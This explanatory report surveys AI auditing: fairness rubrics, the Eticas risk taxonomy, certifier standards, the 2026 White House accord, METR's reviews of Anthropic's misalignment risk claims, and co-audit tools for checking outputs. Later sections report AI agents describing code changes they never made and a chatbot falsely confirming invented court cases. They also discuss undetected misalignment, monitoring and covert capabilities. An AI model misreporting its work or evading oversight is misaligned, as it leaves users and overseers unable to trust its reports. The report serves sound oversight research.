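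The checks on results are much less definite. The auditor verifies that the organisation has documented its bias assessments and that these follow its own fairness policy and any applicable regulations. There is no metric or pass mark. Suppose the hospital's policy requires only that the triage tool be equally accurate overall for men and women. Most patients are not urgent, so the tool could meet this requirement while missing a much larger share of urgent cases among women than among men. The hospital would pass that check because it had followed its policy.

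For human supervision, the auditor checks that the organisation has documented its procedures, put them into practice and measured how well they work. The organisation again chooses the measures, so the hospital could simply count how many nurses completed the training.

Some checks are also hard for a customer to carry out. One bias check is whether the developers used fairness constraints or similar techniques when building the model. A hospital that bought its tool can't see this and would have to rely on the vendor's answer. Another check, for data classification, requires the auditor to examine a sample of items but doesn't specify how many.

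### Turning a test result into a grade

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* comes closest to giving the auditor a number. Eticas, a company that sells AI audits, divides AI risks into 70 subcategories and maps them to 18 outside frameworks, including the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework. Each subcategory is meant to be narrow enough to test with a single procedure, so Eticas splits any risk that would take two different methods to assess.

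*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* also separates each risk from the ways it can appear. For example, unequal outcomes for protected groups can appear as fewer opportunities, worse service, barriers for disabled people, or disadvantages for people who belong to several groups at once. Two auditors might both report that they tested a CV screener for fairness, even though one compared selection rates and the other checked whether blind applicants could use the form. If they used the taxonomy's labels, a reader could see that these were different tests.

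The paper follows one risk, the leaking of personal information, through to a grade. The test data come from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark, and cover a March 2023 version of GPT-4. A tester puts someone's email address into the model's input and checks whether the model reveals it. In the harder versions, the input also includes examples of a model revealing such information.

| Examples of leaking in the input | Addresses revealed | Severity (0 to 5) |
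|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

The worst severity determines the grade, which is E, the lowest. A separate label, "systemic", means that more than one test went badly. The average leak rate of 45% would hide the most useful finding, that the model's protection worked until somebody made a modest effort to get around it.

Two auditors who use the same tests and thresholds would get the same E, so the remaining disagreement is about the thresholds. Eticas gives the highest severity when a model reveals at least 60% of the information a user entered, but sets the limit at 30% for information memorised from training data, because users have some awareness of what they typed. That makes sense when people enter their own details, but in a hospital the nurse types in the information and the patient is harmed by the leak, so the argument for the more lenient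 limit seems to fail.

Eticas describes these thresholds as a first attempt. It also lets auditors in regulated sectors raise the severity after a single leak, whatever the rate, which brings back some of the judgement the thresholds were meant to remove.

A larger obstacle to consistency is that Eticas keeps most of the method private, for a commercial reason that the paper discloses. It has published 32 of the 70 subcategories and discloses the thresholds in full for only one risk, so other auditors can use the same risk names but can't reproduce most of the grades. Eticas has run the full procedure in only two of its five core areas, privacy and fairness, using benchmark data rather than a client's system.

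A more basic limit is that mapping a test to several frameworks doesn't give them a shared pass mark. Eticas links the leaking of personal information to seven frameworks, so an auditor could file one test result under all seven. This saves work and makes omissions easier to spot. But linking a test to Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't establish what leak rate is acceptable, because the article doesn't specify one.

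### Rules for the certifiers

Another way to get consistent audits is to regulate the auditors. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to bodies that certify companies' AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems.

Under the general standard, a certifier must manage threats to its impartiality and can't sell consulting on management systems to the companies it certifies. Whoever decides whether to grant a certificate must not have carried out the audit. The first audit has two stages, the certifier returns at least once a year, and the company needs recertification after three years. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements, including what the audit team must know about the technology and how the certifier should work out how long an audit needs.

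Requiring minimum competence and a second reviewer should prevent some careless verdicts, and requiring a minimum amount of time makes it harder for certifiers to compete by doing less work. New York City's law has few of these safeguards, since anyone who is independent in the narrow legal sense can perform a bias audit there.

But these rules apply to the auditor, and the audit criteria still come from ISO/IEC 42001, which lets the company set its own accuracy target. So two well-trained teams might both certify the triage vendor without deciding whether finding 60% of urgent patients is enough.

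### Whether auditors would agree

The direct way to test any of these methods is to give several auditors the same evidence, have them grade it separately and compare the results. Kim and colleagues did not do this. The "substantial agreement" they report was between two researchers who sorted statements from interview transcripts into themes. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* contains no such comparison either, and the mock audit in Amsterdam produced no grades to compare.

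Some indirect evidence comes from New York, where state auditors found far more potential violations than the city's department had found at the same companies. But the state auditors may also have put in much more effort, so unclear criteria may not explain the whole gap.

Agreement between auditors would be especially important for a rubric in which the lowest grade decides the outcome. Suppose a system deserves Intermediate on all 82 grades, and a careful auditor mistakenly gives a Basic once in every 50 grades. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of making no mistakes is 0.98^82, or about 19%, so the system would miss the top rating it deserves about four times in five. Two such auditors would give it the same overall rating 69% of the time, but nearly always because both had made at least one mistake.

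A study would therefore have to compare individual grades as well as overall ratings, and correct for chance agreement. If two auditors each grade 90% of subcategories Intermediate or better, they will agree on whether a subcategory reaches that level 82% of the time, even if they assign the grades at random.

Certifiers or regulators could run such a study fairly cheaply with anonymised case files. It would also show which words auditors interpret differently. If half the auditors counted a crash alert as automatic monitoring and half did not, the rubric's writers could add a sentence saying whether it counts.

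### Consistency, context and box-ticking

Auditors who apply the same method can agree and still be wrong, because they all repeat the method's mistakes. For example, two auditors will calculate the same impact ratio for a hiring tool, but both can miss that men take most of the top 20 places.

The experts who spoke to Kim and colleagues disagreed about how much a framework should standardise. One valued a shared understanding of good practice. Another said repeatedly that the framework was too high-level, and three suggested versions for particular domains, partly because companies would be more willing to use them. Kim and colleagues respond that auditors should adapt the questions to each case and need training to do so. Adapting them seems unavoidable, since a nurse can't answer a question about "problem formulation" as it stands. But two auditors who reword a question differently may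 get different answers and so give different grades.

Sector-specific rubrics look like the better compromise. A rubric for emergency medicine could set a minimum recall and specify who decides which cases were urgent, neither of which makes sense in a rubric that also covers document tagging. Eticas lets auditors adjust its tests and thresholds for a sector. Somebody would still have to choose the minimum, but doctors could debate a specific number, and every hospital's auditor would then use the same one.

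Detailed rubrics also make it easier for a company to pass on paper without changing its practices. Ten of the 82 grades in Kim and colleagues' framework are for documentation. The lowest grade sets the overall rating, so a Lagging grade for missing documents lowers it as much as one for having no plan for harm. A company could quickly fix the missing documents by hiring a good writer. Kim and colleagues worry about such "performative compliance" and suggest studying whether publishing the reports regularly would discourage it. Publication would let outsiders challenge a flattering grade, but it would also give companies another reason not to volunteer. One of the experts, a lawyer at a large car maker, already could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

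## Outside audits of frontier AI developers

In September 2026, six large AI companies promised to hire outside auditors. An audit of a frontier developer, a company that builds the most advanced models, can cover more than a single product. It may examine the developer's safety policy, which sets out how the company will test and control its models, and its claims about how dangerous those models are. The claim that a model's risk is low is at least as hard to test as the claim that its accuracy is appropriate.

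### The White House accord and its timetable

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has four points, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Companies must adopt internal controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, where alignment means roughly that a model behaves as its developer intends. Internal teams deal with the risks they find, outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee oversees the findings and the response. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it.

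The accord contained no dates. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| What each company should have | By |
|---|---|
| A team of its own that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
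| A published plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal standards that set a minimum for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A first compliance review by independent board members (an aim, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Awkwardly, a company also has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to apply. The standards are internal, so six companies could write six different sets.

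The controls are supposed to ensure that models do not access technical systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If the company had listed in advance which systems each model may use, an auditor could test this by comparing the list with the access logs. Without such a list, the company could decide after an incident which access counted as expected.

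### What an auditor can conclude before criteria exist

Suppose a developer tells its auditor that it monitors what its models do when staff use them. The auditor examines a month of logs and finds that the monitoring software checked 96% of sessions. She can report that figure, compare it with the company's public statements and point out any control that the company has documented but not put in place. But she can't conclude that the monitoring is adequate, because nobody has settled what share of sessions is enough.

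If the company had promised in its safety policy to check 99% of sessions, the auditor could report that it had broken the promise. But the company could then lower the promise to 95% and pass the next audit without improving anything.

Developers do revise these policies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes since the previous report, including updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Fast-changing technology can be a good reason to update a threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts a dispute about an earlier revision. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. An auditor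 who checks only whether Anthropic follows its current policy would not have to decide whether the change was justified, but the value of her finding depends heavily on that question.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark. Cotra still considers outside evaluators valuable, but thinks the evidence must be public before anyone can develop proper standards from it.

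Her objection applies most strongly to claims about loss of control, and much less to whether a board committee met or staff followed up an alert, which an ordinary auditor can check from records.

### Rules for the auditors, and the case for starting anyway

Two people who sell audits have objected that the accord contains no rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report on controls it helped to design. She wants minimum qualifications, transparent methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on the quality of audits.

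Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argues that a credible market also keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Both firms could gain from such rules. Desai's article discloses that Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and requiring accreditation would tend to shift clients to it from less formal evaluators. But New York City's experience with bias auditors, who need no training or approval, supports the firms' argument. Desai also accepts that her profession lacks some of the necessary expertise, since people who can check internal controls may not know how models behave.

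The case for starting with voluntary audits is mostly practical. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse, so the realistic alternative may be no federal audit requirement. At the accord's launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that "this is a start". The accord may lead to binding requirements, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give it legal force.

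Early audits could also help people write better criteria. A legislator choosing a monitoring threshold today would largely be guessing, but after a few audits she could see what developers achieve and which records they keep. This would require auditors to publish their methods and at least some results. If they reported only in confidence to each developer's board, the next auditor would start with little more knowledge than the first ones had.

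Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, doubts that voluntary steps are worth much. He told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. He may be right about what is eventually needed, but that would not be a reason to put off the audits.

### Choices in a compliance review

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives developers detailed advice on setting up outside reviews of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A safety framework is a policy for keeping catastrophic risks at an acceptable level, and twelve companies had published one by May 2025. The advice covers only these **compliance reviews**, not **adequacy reviews**, which assess whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are enough to control the risks.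 Homewood and colleagues avoid the word "audit" because audits tend to be more formal and provide more assurance.

**Who reviews.** The candidates include the Big Four accounting firms, evaluation organisations such as METR, consultancies, AI audit firms, security auditors and law firms. A company can also combine them, for instance by having accountants check the records while an evaluation firm judges the model tests. (METR is among the organisations that employed the paper's authors.)

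Reviewers could receive structural information (such as organisation charts), procedural information (such as internal reports), operational information (such as interviews with staff) and technical information (such as code and monitoring systems). Each kind can show things the others can't. For example, an interview might reveal that nobody consults the head of safety named on a chart. But wider access creates security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest precautions such as recording which files reviewers open and having them read sensitive documents in a supervised room.

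An outside reviewer could judge compliance in several ways when a developer's framework includes a promise to retest a model after any "significant" improvement. The reviewer could apply the framework as written and decide what counts as significant. Alternatively, somebody could first translate the promise into controls, such as requiring a named manager to compare each new version with a stated threshold and file the result before release. The reviewer would then check whether each control exists. The reviewer could also grade the retesting process against levels of maturity, as in Kim and colleagues' rubric. Using controls makes compliance easiest to check consistently, but whoever writes them decides what the promise meant.

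Public disclosure of an audit can range from nothing, to a bare acknowledgement that a review took place, to a detailed report with follow-up actions. A company could also give its board or a regulator more information than it gives the public.

Homewood and colleagues combine these choices, and two others, into three packages:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | Big Four firm and domain experts |
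| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Basis for judgement | The framework as written | A light set of controls | A comprehensive set of controls |
| Public disclosure | That the review happened | The overall result | A summary report |
| Response to failings | No delays | Delay certain actions until a few key areas comply | Delay certain actions until key areas comply |
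| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist package would meet the December deadline, which requires only that a company hire an auditor. It would not achieve the accord's aim of finding out whether the controls work, because an organisation chart does not show this.

Even the comprehensive package does not settle whether a company's framework is adequate, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak one. The expected benefits are also somewhat uncertain. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees perform better when they expect an audit and may tell a reviewer things they have kept from management, but this research comes from other fields. Homewood and colleagues also warn that employees may censor themselves.

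### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has gone beyond checking compliance and reviewed Anthropic's claims about risk. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published one of its reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October.

They reviewed the claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a guide to the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic's previous report had rated this risk "very low". Anthropic bases its "low" rating on eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to pervade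 a model's behaviour without anybody knowing. Others concern how far safeguards would limit the harm.

To check such a claim, a reviewer has to judge whether the tests, records and arguments together make it reasonable. The reviewer can't calculate a rate, as a tester can with the triage tool, because nobody has a sample of AI catastrophes to count.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". For an earlier review in 2025, Anthropic also shared drafts and other materials, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had the right to veto the October 2026 review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusion.

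The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even this modest access was useful.

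### Agreeing with a conclusion without accepting its evidence

It may seem odd to agree that a risk is low and reject much of the case for it, but the two judgements answer different questions. Suppose a reviewer is already 90% sure that the risk is low, because of what she knows about the models' abilities. The company then runs its tests and finds no serious problem. If the tests come out clean 90% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is higher, she should now be about 91% sure:

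(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.91

She agrees with the company, but its tests have added only one percentage point to her confidence. If the tests came out clean only 5% of the time when the risk was higher, the same result would make her more than 99% sure. Whether the evidence is adequate therefore depends largely on whether the tests would have found a problem if there had been one, and Jurkovic and colleagues doubted that they would have.

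In an earlier review, from May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development in any domain. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key domain.

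METR agreed that the risk is very low, but the most useful part of its review is the finding that Anthropic's own method had not established this. If Anthropic used the same survey for a more capable model, a reassuring answer would again be weak evidence, and the outside evidence might no longer be reassuring. The October conclusion has a similar limit, because an argument based on what models can't do has to be made again whenever they improve.

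METR's May review also separated its objections into problems with the reasoning and problems with the information presented, and recommended better surveys. This is a sensible way to report before pass marks exist, because the company learns what to fix and readers can see which objections concern facts and which concern judgement. METR expected Anthropic to update its report, so it wrote a second review to match the update but told readers to rely on the original review. Otherwise, a company could correct its report after the review and appear never to have made the mistakes.

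### More access for the auditor, less evidence for the reader

Five days before the October review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic argued that it cannot publish all safety-relevant information because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Outsiders would therefore examine the unpublished information and publish reasoned conclusions.

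In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are consistent, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. METR's uncertainty shows that a company's own threshold can be hard to apply, even for reviewers with extensive internal data.

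Readers can't check much of the auditor's reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. This is better than letting the developer veto publication, since the public might then never learn of an unfavourable review, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement.

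*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. METR's published reviews are fairly critical, which is some evidence that these ties have not made it timid, but the reviews can't show what METR would do if a seriously damaging finding threatened its access.

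The pool of suitable reviewers also seems small. METR assessed risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and it is one of four assessors with which OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November. Using the same reviewer makes it easier to compare developers, but that reviewer's blind spots could affect its assessments of all of them.

OpenAI presented those agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this plausible and praises the choice of assessors, but objects that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators the same access as employees. Altman's promise is easier to audit than the accord's commitments, because someone could compare the assessors' permissions with those of OpenAI's own safety staff. The accord provides no similar comparison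 for judging whether an outside assessment was thorough enough.

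## Co-audit: tools that help people check one AI output

Even a system that has passed a careful audit will sometimes give a wrong answer, and the person who receives it has to notice. *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) defines co-audit as any check of an AI output that a person makes with a tool's help, whether or not the tool itself uses AI. The researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells AI assistants, and the idea came out of an internal workshop there.

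### Three possible verdicts

Using a generative model is a cycle with three steps. The user writes a prompt, the model responds, and the user audits the response by comparing it with what she wanted. Suppose a hospital doctor asks a model to draft a letter listing a patient's medicines for his family doctor. She can reach three verdicts:

- **The response is right.** She signs the letter, and the cycle ends.
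- **The response is wrong.** The letter leaves out a blood thinner. She adds it by hand, or changes the prompt and checks the new draft.
- **The request was wrong.** The list is complete, but on reading it she realises that the family doctor needs to know which medicines changed in hospital. She asks for something else or rewrites the letter herself.

The kind of mistake a user finds matters, because rewording a request doesn't help if she asked for the wrong thing. In a later version of *Co-audit*, Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2024) set wrong requests aside as a broader problem, but they note that a tool can expose one by accident. For example, if a tool warns that the word "demand" isn't polite enough for an email, the user may keep the word because she really wanted a formal email.

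In co-audit, an output is a mistake if it doesn't match what the user intended. "Cairo is the capital of Egypt" is true, but it is a mistake if the user asked about Eritrea. By the same logic, a biased summary is a mistake only if the user wanted an unbiased one. Co-audit therefore does little to protect people other than the user. For example, a recruiter who is happy with a slanted summary of a CV has no mistake to correct, even if the summary is unfair to the applicant.

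### What co-audit is not

An AI audit covers a whole system or organisation, while co-audit covers a single response. If a triage tool finds only 60% of urgent cases, a nurse can't discover this by checking its output for one patient, because the rate is measured across many patients. She also can't tell from that rate whether the tool is wrong about a particular patient.

AI can also help with system audits. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in which AI agents suggest test prompts, point out possible failures and draft reports for a person auditing a whole generative system. This isn't co-audit, because the person is judging the system rather than one output. Other researchers use the term "co-piloted auditing" for accountants using a model to help them examine a company's books, which isn't co-audit either. If an accountant used a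 tool to check the model's summary of a contract, that check would be co-audit.

### Turning code back into plain language

Microsoft researchers built two co-audit prototypes for Excel. In both, the user types a request, and Codex, a since-discontinued OpenAI model, writes Python code to carry it out. The user sees the results but not the code, which many spreadsheet users couldn't read.

*What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) describes the first prototype, which uses a method called **grounded abstraction matching**. After the model's code has run, a separate program translates it into short steps in plain English. The user can edit these steps and send them back to the model as a new request. The translation follows fixed rules, so the steps describe the code that actually ran, whereas a model asked to explain its own code might describe something else.

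One of their examples is a journalist with a table of about twenty astronauts who asks for the average length of each astronaut's missions. The code has to count the missions, and it does so by counting how often "STS", the label for Space Shuttle flights, appears in the list. The first row below comes from the paper, and the other two are invented:

| Astronaut | Hours in space | Missions | Count of "STS" | Calculated average | Correct average |
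|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Acaba | 3,307 | STS-119, ISS-31/32 | 1 | 3,307 | 1,653.5 |
| B | 400 | STS-90, STS-95 | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| C | 300 | Apollo 11, Apollo 12 | 0 | (blank) | 150 |

The journalist will probably notice the blank cell. The error in Acaba's average is easier to miss because the number looks plausible, even though it is twice what it should be. The plain-language steps show the cause of both errors. Step 1 adds a column for the result, and step 2 divides each astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS" appears in the list of missions.

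She realises she can count the commas in each list and add one, so she edits step 2 and runs the request again. Acaba's average becomes 1,653.5.

She should then check the result again, because the model has written new code. Liu and colleagues tested how stable this process was by sending unedited steps back to the model, and the new code gave the same output only about 85% of the time.

In their user study, 12 people used this prototype and 12 used a version that gave general advice on writing requests, such as breaking the task into steps. Everyone completed all three tasks, so the study can't show whether the plain-language steps prevent wrong answers. The prototype group took about 33 minutes on average and the other group took 28, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

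The two groups differed more in how they recovered from failures. People who saw the steps were better at recognising a partly correct answer and building on it. They moved on to the next part of a task 19 times, compared with 7 in the other group. In a task to count New Orleans's Super Bowl wins, one participant saw immediately that the code had searched the "Host City" column instead of "Winner". Participants also said the steps made them more confident. That is useful only if people become more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, which the study didn't measure.

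### Splitting a calculation into columns

Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues (2023) point out in *ColDeco* that a description of the code can match the user's intent without revealing that the code fails on some of the data. Their prototype keeps the plain-language descriptions and adds two features.

**Helper columns** show a calculation's intermediate results. The user clicks to split the calculation into parts, and each part appears as a new column in the spreadsheet. She can split those columns again until she finds the part that went wrong.

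**Summary rows** are examples of the different ways the code behaves. ColDeco labels each value in a row, including intermediate results, by simple properties such as whether it is an error, empty text or a positive number. It then groups rows with the same labels and shows one row from each group.

Ferdowsi and colleagues didn't test the astronaut table, but we can apply their rules to it. The helper column would show the count of "STS", so the journalist could see a 1 next to Acaba's two missions. The summary rows would help less. Astronaut C would be in a separate group because C's count is zero, which would draw attention to the blank cell. But Acaba and B would be in the same group, since all their numbers are positive. If ColDeco showed B as the example, the whole group would look correct.

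Summary rows work better when a sensible method fails on unusual data. In the paper's example, an analyst asks for people's initials, and the code joins the first letters of the first, middle and last names. The description sounds right, but two of the 11 people have no middle name, so their initials come out blank. ColDeco puts these two rows in their own group.

In the user study, 24 participants each judged four generated columns, with up to seven minutes per column. Two columns were correct, and two had bugs that affected a few rows. Participants recognised the correct columns in 43 of 48 attempts, but diagnosed the faulty ones in only 20 of 48. Of the other 28 attempts, 16 ran out of time and 12 ended in a wrong diagnosis. Ferdowsi and colleagues tentatively conclude that users can diagnose such code if they have enough time. This seems a little generous given the 12 wrong diagnoses,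 although time pressure may have caused some of those too.

Each participant had helper columns for only half of the tasks, and there was no sign that the columns improved accuracy. On one faulty column, 2 of the 12 people with helper columns found the bug, compared with 7 of the 12 without them. To reach that bug, users had to split the calculation four times. Participants still gave helper columns an average rating of 4.5 out of 5, so people can like a checking tool that doesn't measurably improve their accuracy. Everybody had some of ColDeco's features, so the study can't show whether the tool is better than an ordinary spreadsheet.

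### When checking is worth the time

Gordon and colleagues list several things that determine how much co-audit a task needs:

- **Cost of error.** A wrong formula may not matter in a rough analysis, but it could be disastrous in a major business decision.
- **Ease of detection.** Anyone can see that a hand in a picture has six fingers, but a mistake in several hundred lines of code can be very hard to find.
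- **Frequency.** A tool that people use for every small suggestion has to be as quick as a spelling checker. One that they use only before finishing a document can show much more detail.
- **Expertise.** A doctor and a patient need different information to check the same medical advice.
- **Volume.** If a hospital produces 200 letters a day and each takes five minutes to check, the checks take almost 17 hours of staff time.

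A rough calculation can combine these factors. Suppose 4% of the hospital's letters contain a serious mistake, and a five-minute check catches 60% of these. Staff then spend about 208 minutes for each mistake they catch (5 divided by 0.04 × 0.6). The checks are worthwhile if a serious mistake does more harm than losing three and a half hours of staff time, which is probably true of a missing blood thinner. A tool can reduce the time spent per mistake caught by speeding up checks or helping staff catch more mistakes.

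### Ten design principles

Gordon and colleagues also propose ten principles for designing co-audit tools, which fall into six groups:

| Purpose | Principles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expose the system's interpretation | Teach users to write effective prompts; use visuals as well as text | Editable plain-language steps |
| Link claims to sources | Cite reliable sources; connect parts of the output to the prompt or source document | nl2spec, which links each part of a logical formula to the words it came from |
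| Direct attention to likely errors | Highlight what is most likely to be wrong | A search tool that colours figures by the model's confidence |
| Offer alternatives | Let users choose between several options | LEAP, which offers several pieces of code with a preview of each |
| Bring in a second person | Have someone else help with the check | A colleague who reviews the output |
| Keep checks independent and affordable | Don't rely only on the model to check itself; reuse tools made for checking human work; make sure the check is worth the user's time | FxD, a debugger for spreadsheet formulas |

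The principles came from discussions among Microsoft employees, and nobody had tested them as a set, though there is some evidence for individual ones. For example, users of the search tool found incorrect information faster when it highlighted figures by confidence. But if the model gives a wrong figure high confidence, highlighting could lead users to look in the wrong place. Citations can also mislead, since a source can be real and reliable without supporting the claim next to it.

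The principles can also conflict. Every extra chart, source or alternative gives the user more to read, which makes it harder to keep checks quick.

### Why a model shouldn't be the only check on itself

The standard cautionary example is a lawyer who used ChatGPT in 2023 to write a legal motion, which cited court cases that didn't exist. When he asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it generated a reply that they were and that he could find them in reputable databases. He submitted the motion, and the judge fined him.

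The lawyer's second question gave him almost no new evidence, because whatever led the model to invent the cases could also lead it to confirm them. Searching a legal database would have been a real check. Today's models can often run that search themselves, and the user can then open the cases it returns.

A tool called ChatProtect asks a model the same question several times and looks for contradictions between the answers. This method can catch mistakes that vary from one answer to the next, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

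Models' descriptions of their own work can be wrong too. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) written by AI coding agents. Some descriptions claimed changes that the agent had not made. Only 1.7% of the pull requests had serious mismatches, but a reviewer who read only the descriptions would have missed them.

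### Long documents

Many AI products now cite their sources, but the user may still have to search a long list of documents for the relevant passage. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that splits each sentence of a summary into separate claims and searches the source documents for evidence. A language model then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence, and the user can click on a claim to see the passages the label is based on.

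In one example, a summary describes Hurricane Harvey as strengthening quickly over warm water and reaching Texas as a Category 5 storm. The prototype marks the first claim as supported and the second as contradicted, because Harvey was a Category 4 storm according to a source. A reader could have missed the contradiction if the whole sentence had a single citation.

The prototype also arranges the documents on a map, where users can spot topics that the summary leaves out. In a study with 18 participants, people who had the map answered 8.6 of 10 questions correctly on average, compared with 6.3 for those who had a plain list. Both versions labelled the claims, so the study tested the effect of the map, not the labels. A language model produces the labels, so users who accept them without opening the passages are again relying on a model to check AI output.

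*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to questions about scientific papers. The prototype shows which claims in an answer lack support and which claims in the papers the answer omits. Omissions are particularly hard to notice without help because the answer contains nothing to click on.

Designers also have to decide how much of a source to show. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes BLIP, a tool that finds the smallest passage that supports an answer. Its eight test users said it showed the right amount of information 82% of the time. But one passage named a police officer under the heading "Use of force details" and left it unclear whether he had used force. A slightly longer passage might have made this clear.

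### Code and plans

Coding agents can change many files at once, so some products let users check the plan before the agent writes anything. Claude Code, Codex (now the name of OpenAI's coding agent) and Cursor all have a plan mode for this. Like the plain-language steps in a spreadsheet, the plan shows how the agent interpreted the request, but the user sees it before the work starts.

A plan can still depend on hidden assumptions. One developer described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction, which another team had documented deep in its own wiki. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed him and nine others for *Waypoint*, then built a tool that turns an agent's plan into a structured document. The document lists the agent's assumptions separately, along with acceptance criteria, which state what the finished code must do. The developer can challenge an assumption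 or add a criterion, and the agent revises the plan. In a study with 16 developers, those using Waypoint made more corrections to what the software should do and how to test it. They also felt more in control, but spent longer on the review.

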